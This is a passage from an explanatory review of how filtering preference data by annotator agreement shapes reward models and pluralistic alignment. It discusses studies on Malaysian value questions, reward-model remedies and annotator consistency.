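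The researchers also used these estimates to keep minority tastes without changing everything else. They fitted a personal weight for the prose-or-list feature using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations. Adjusting this one feature raised AUROC on the annotator's other choices by up to 1.1 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Measuring a filter's effect directly

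Running these methods on a dataset before and after filtering would show directly which criteria a filter removes. No published study appears to have done this with comparison pairs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how language models assign responsibility and blame in social situations, is the nearest example. It compares its dataset before and after removing 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had labeled them differently.

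The mix of topics hardly changed. The shares of three relationship types moved by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the shares of the reasoning categories by at most 2.4. The labels changed more. In one part of the dataset, the share of questions labelled "no blame" rose from 18.3% to 20.8%. The published counts imply that the filter removed about 5% of those questions but about 17% of that part of the dataset. These labels are two experts' judgments about single situations, but they still show that checking topics alone can miss a shift in what a model would learn from the labels.

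MultiPref would be a good dataset for a similar test on comparison pairs, since it has four votes for each of about 10,000 pairs. Researchers could learn one set of features from all the pairs, use it for both versions of the data, and then make two comparisons.

The first comparison is between each feature's frequency in the kept pairs and its frequency in the removed pairs. If a filter removed the 39% of pairs that Zhang and colleagues call contested, and a feature appeared in about 15% of pairs, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points would be statistically significant even after correcting for tests of 32 features.

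The second measure is how strongly each feature affects the choice, estimated from all the votes and again from the filtered labels. Movva and colleagues found that using prose instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate in Community Alignment by 48 percentage points, which corresponds to lists winning about 74% of the time. If three people judged each such pair and a filter kept only unanimous verdicts, 42% of the pairs would remain, and lists would win 96% of them. The feature would become rarer in the data, but its apparent effect would nearly double to about 92 points, which a count of the remaining taste pairs would not show.

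Neither comparison would establish whether filtering favors correctness. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Researchers would need to add correctness labels from a language model, as *Feedback Forensics* does, or preferably from people who had checked the answers.

The same tools can examine reward models. Researchers could train one model on the filtered pairs and another on an equally large random sample, have both choose between the same new responses, and treat each model's choices as annotator labels. Comparing the estimated effects of each criterion would show whether the filter had changed what the reward model values, and by how much.

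## What filtering means for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect or serve a range of human values instead of a single averaged one. A system can do this in several ways, which need different information. Agreement filtering seems to work against pluralism because it deletes evidence that people want different things, though preference datasets often lack some of the needed information even before filtering.

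### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment. A question from Malaysia shows how they differ. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges of the Bumiputera, the country's Malay and indigenous majority. Overall, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

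- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. Asked about the privileges, it would explain both positions. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies. It could set out the issue as many East Malaysians see it, for example.
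- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If many people asked it for a view, it would favor each side about half the time.

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. It is reasonable if suggestive evidence or a significant part of the population supports it. An agreement filter is a rough test for correct answers, but pluralism is mostly about reasonable ones.

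### What a filtered dataset still holds

For Overton pluralism, a developer needs to know which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and polling people on which groups meet a minimum level of support. Comparison pairs were a poor source for this even before filtering, because the losing response may be reasonable and the winner of a bad pair may not be. Vote counts help a little, because a response that two of five people preferred has some support, but Nvidia's recipe deletes those two votes.

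Developers who filter out contested pairs can get a range of answers in other ways. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined separate models for different communities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions an argument that ordinary alignment already allows for Overton pluralism because long responses tend to include a few viewpoints. However, Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so a reward model may teach a chatbot to leave out other viewpoints.

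Steerable pluralism requires data that links judgments to perspectives. If the perspective is a criterion, such as concision or formality, a filtered dataset may be enough, as long as each pair is labeled with the criterion that decided it. If the perspective belongs to a group of people, developers need to know who cast which votes, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't include. In that case, filtering also removes the pairs that best distinguish one group from another.

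Distributional pluralism requires a model to match the share of a named population that prefers each answer, and filtering exaggerates majorities. If a developer kept only the unanimous verdicts of three-person panels on the Malaysian question, panels drawn from the whole country would still produce almost evenly divided labels. But if every annotator were a young Malay, and everyone outside the 73% who favor keeping the privileges opposed them, about 95% of the labels would favor keeping them.

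Sorensen and colleagues provide some early evidence that training after the initial language-modelling stage reduces distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. After this training, the distance to US answers rose from 0.43 to 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and US answers was 0.26. These are old models, and the comparison covers all of the later training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from filtering.

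### More than one acceptable answer

Chua and colleagues tested how often a question has several acceptable answers. They drew topics from Malaysian online discussions, had a language model write prompts about them, and collected one response to each prompt from each of three models. Three people from a pool of twenty Malaysian participants judged each prompt's responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept all three responses or none. The final data cover 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

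On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the second.

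The 79% is less informative than it looks because it follows from how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, at least two of three people would have accepted any given response about 72% of the time, and at least two responses would have reached that threshold on about 80% of prompts. Random acceptance would also give two or more unanimously accepted responses on 18% of prompts, close to the 21.5% that Chua and colleagues report. The written reasons are better evidence that people accepted different responses on coherent grounds, but the main examples cover only four prompts.

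The study has other limits. The researchers selected 44 people to cover Malaysia's main ethnic groups and a range of ages, but only 20 remained after quality checks and other losses. They assigned prompts at random, so the three people judging a regional question might all have come from other regions. They argue that 79% is therefore probably an underestimate, though people with less at stake might accept more responses.

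Chua and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps a single winner for each prompt. They didn't train a reward model or remove any pairs, so their result applies less directly to filtering. A Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, scores every response and can give two good ones similar scores. When most people find two responses acceptable, comparing them will often produce ties, weak preferences or split votes. Filters tend to remove such pairs, and with them the evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

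### The case for filtering

A defender of filtering could accept all of this and still argue that a general reward model is the wrong place for pluralism. Most chatbots need one default way of behaving before the user says anything about themselves, and shared standards are the easiest to justify to everyone. Even advocates of pluralism accept limits. Sorensen and colleagues say that varied answers are undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, and that a model that copies a population will also express that population's harmful opinions. In their work on pairwise calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

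Defenders of filtering can also point out that some disagreement contains no preferences worth keeping. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases from the PRISM study in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real opinion. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so they can't show how common the problem is, but a dataset that treated every such rating as evidence of a person's values would preserve noise.

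Finally, defenders of filtering can argue that differences in taste should be handled at a later stage. Someone who wants short answers can ask for them, and developers can add personalised reward models that learn from each user's choices. On this view, the general reward model should learn only what nearly everyone wants.

### Why taste can't wait

The last argument fails because a reward model trained on filtered data must still have preferences about taste. Every response has a length, a tone and a format, and the reward model gives the whole response one number. Tone still affects that number after the pairs that compare two tones are removed, and the model learns the value of each tone from the few such pairs that survive, from whatever tone correct answers happened to have, or from the text it was trained on before preference training.

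Suppose annotators split evenly between a technical and a simple explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and the filter drops the pair. The reward model still scores both kinds of explanation. If it happens to score the technical one a point higher, and the two start out equally likely, a chatbot trained with β = 1 will choose the technical one 73% of the time. With β = 3, it will do so 95% of the time, even though the annotators were evenly split.

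Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Those models had trained on the contested pairs, and there is no reason to expect filtering to make a reward model less decisive. The training experiments don't settle this, because Ali and colleagues' consensus set was much smaller than their full data.

Letting users instruct a chatbot to suit their tastes also works better for some disagreements than for others. A user can ask for fewer bullet points, but usually can't tell a chatbot to adopt a different policy on refusals, which divided annotators in MultiPref. Many users will never state a preference, so they get whatever default the reward model has produced. Personalisation also requires a chatbot that can still change its behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model aligned so heavily to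 one attribute that nobody can steer it away is of little use to people who don't share that attribute.

The argument for a single default also has a gap, because developers can't use agreement to choose that default when people disagree. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average value, but a developer looking for common ground would choose the first. Votes between the two would split evenly, so an agreement filter would usually drop the pair. A developer who wants a fair compromise therefore needs information that filtering removes, plus some measure of how strongly people feel.

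### Which tasks call for agreement

The argument about errors is much stronger for some judgments than for others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labelling tasks into three types by how subjective they are.

| Type of task | Example | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content | Counting how often a name appears in a document | Someone made a mistake |
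| Latent pattern content | Saying what an ambiguous image shows | The guidelines are unclear, or the item is ambiguous |
| Latent projective content | Identifying sexist or political language | People are drawing on different experiences and beliefs |

They recommend resolving disagreement on the first type and recording it on the other two. They don't treat all subjective disagreement as meaningful, because tired or confused annotators make mistakes on every kind of task. To reduce these mistakes, they suggest pilot studies, practice rounds and short sessions.

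High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good, either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that classified television programs by violence. The researchers worked hard to get their annotators to agree, and *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators applied the rules consistently, but the result didn't match what most viewers would call violent.

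A comparison pair often combines all three types. One response may get a sum right but follow the requested format less closely and have a colder tone than the other. A single vote on the pair merges these judgments, so a filter that uses only the votes can't remove disagreement about the sum while keeping disagreement about tone. A developer would have to ask annotators about each criterion separately and filter only the factual judgments, which means paying for more annotation.

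Separate criteria don't solve the problem if agreement decides how much each one counts. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect minority views by training on graded votes instead of a single winner, but it weights each criterion by how much annotators agree on it. Based on the initial agreement scores for correctness, verbosity, complexity and coherence in HelpSteer2, correctness would get 37% of the weight and coherence 13%, instead of 25% each. The method also gives no weight to votes that are very far from the consensus. Both steps are milder forms of agreement filtering.

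Pan and colleagues' test has a related problem. On contested pairs, it gives the best score to a model that predicts a 50/50 split. If three of four annotators prefer one response, a model that correctly predicts 75% scores worse than one that predicts an even split. Treating every contested pair as a tie avoids overruling the minority, but it ignores the size of the majority.

Kraus and Kroll show how to use contested items to choose a single default. They compared two classifiers that stop a company's chatbot from answering controversial questions. One was much stricter, and the two barely agreed (kappa of 0.09 across 7,795 questions). Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter one had flagged and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the product's users, whether each required a subjective or value-based answer. The raters didn't agree much either (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21),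 but their answers leaned towards yes on most questions, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter classifier.

An agreement filter would probably have removed many of those 50 questions, the only ones that could help with the choice. Without the filter, the company still ends up with one policy that some users will dislike, but it knows roughly how many. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) treat this as a general design problem in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design* and propose that developers decide when disagreement is valuable, whose perspectives to preserve, and how to document and communicate that disagreement.

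### Remedies and their costs

Four proposals would preserve more of the disagreement. They recover different things, and only two of them change how the reward model works.

| Remedy | What it recovers | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing individual votes | How many people dissented and, with anonymous IDs, who dissents repeatedly | Several votes per pair | Doesn't change the reward model by itself |
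| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of people who prefer each response | Vote shares | Every added reward function needs its own training |
| Variance-aware rewards | How divisive each response is | Vote shares and rough quality ratings | Developers may use the variance to penalise divisive answers |
| Filtering by each annotator's consistency | Stable minority judgments | Repeated questions | No test yet on reward models |

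Publishing individual votes is the cheapest remedy, because a developer who filters by agreement has already paid for them. It would let other researchers reverse a filter, apply a different one or measure what it removed. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) call for more datasets to publish these votes, as Nvidia has done for HelpSteer2. They argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of the title), even if it doesn't improve performance.

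Votes can't make up for a narrow pool of annotators. Xu and colleagues compare a preference dataset to an opinion survey and recommend that developers define the population they want to represent and recruit by quota, which they acknowledge costs more. For cases that need a single decision, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. For comparison pairs, this would mean training on the majority label and storing the dissenting votes and reasons with it.

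If a dataset also records annotators' backgrounds, a statistical model may be able to use them to separate errors from real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes one. Such a model can only help with differences that the recorded backgrounds predict, and demographic details often predict people's ratings poorly.

**Pairwise calibrated rewards.** Finding a set of reward functions that exactly matches the annotators' vote shares is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step:

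1. Train a first reward model on the vote shares.
2. For each pair, measure the difference between the actual share and the set's prediction.
3. Train another reward model on those differences and add it to the set.
4. Readjust the weight of every model, and repeat.

They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with up to eight models built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In many cases, two to four models together predicted the vote shares better than any single reward function that must cast its whole vote for one response. That is a low bar. The average majority in their MultiPref data is 63%, so the best such function has an average squared error of at least 0.137, while predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of at most 0.065. A stronger test would compare the set of models with the probabilities from one Bradley-Terry model trained on the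 same vote shares.

Each reward function in a set can train its own chatbot with a consistent outlook, which a single probability can't do. Halpern and colleagues match three uses of the set to the three forms of pluralism. A developer could show users the answers of all the chatbots, let each user pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose one at random according to its weight. Letting users pick has the weakest support, because a reward function learned from anonymous votes may not match the views of any real group. Developers would also have to train, store and run every chatbot.

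**Variance-aware rewards.** Fang and colleagues got the rough quality labels their method needs from an existing reward model or a language model instead of from people. This keeps the cost low, but the labels then reflect how that model scores quality. One version used a Skywork reward model. If that model was trained on filtered pairs, as Skywork-Reward-V2 was, its labels would bring back some of the filter's effect.

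The results depend on the test. Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on MultiPref vote shares. A version with labels from a language model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On PPE Preference, which consists of real users' votes, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model. With HelpSteer3 data, it scored higher than the ordinary model on both tests.

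A developer who knows the spread won't necessarily use it to protect contested answers. Fang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of several responses, and the picks were better when it scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range. They judged the picks with another reward model that gives each response a single score, so "better" here means better by one standard. Suppose a divisive answer has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a bland answer has 0.5 and 0.3. At the tenth percentile, the divisive answer scores −0.28 and the bland one 0.12, so the bland one is picked. Penalizing spread makes sense when the spread reflects uncertainty about quality, but when it reflects different tastes, the penalty favors answers that nobody minds.

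**Consistency within each annotator.** *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* offers the last remedy, which keeps filtering but tests whether each annotator answers consistently instead of whether annotators agree with each other. Developers could repeat a small share of questions to the same annotators instead of collecting extra votes on every pair.

When researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude the views of a particular social group.

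Removing inconsistent annotators might still favor a particular view. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so removing inconsistent people makes the data stricter. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency, but the way they measured inconsistency could also explain part of the gap. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if the same person scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart, which gives people who use the middle of the scale more room to be inconsistent than people who rate nearly everything close to 100. Four of the seven prompt pairs also differed in meaning, so some large differences in ratings may have been careful distinctions.

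The test also misses people who consistently misunderstand the task. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. The researchers say the right fix is clearer questions, and personalisation is appropriate only when people understand the question in the same way and still want different things. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.
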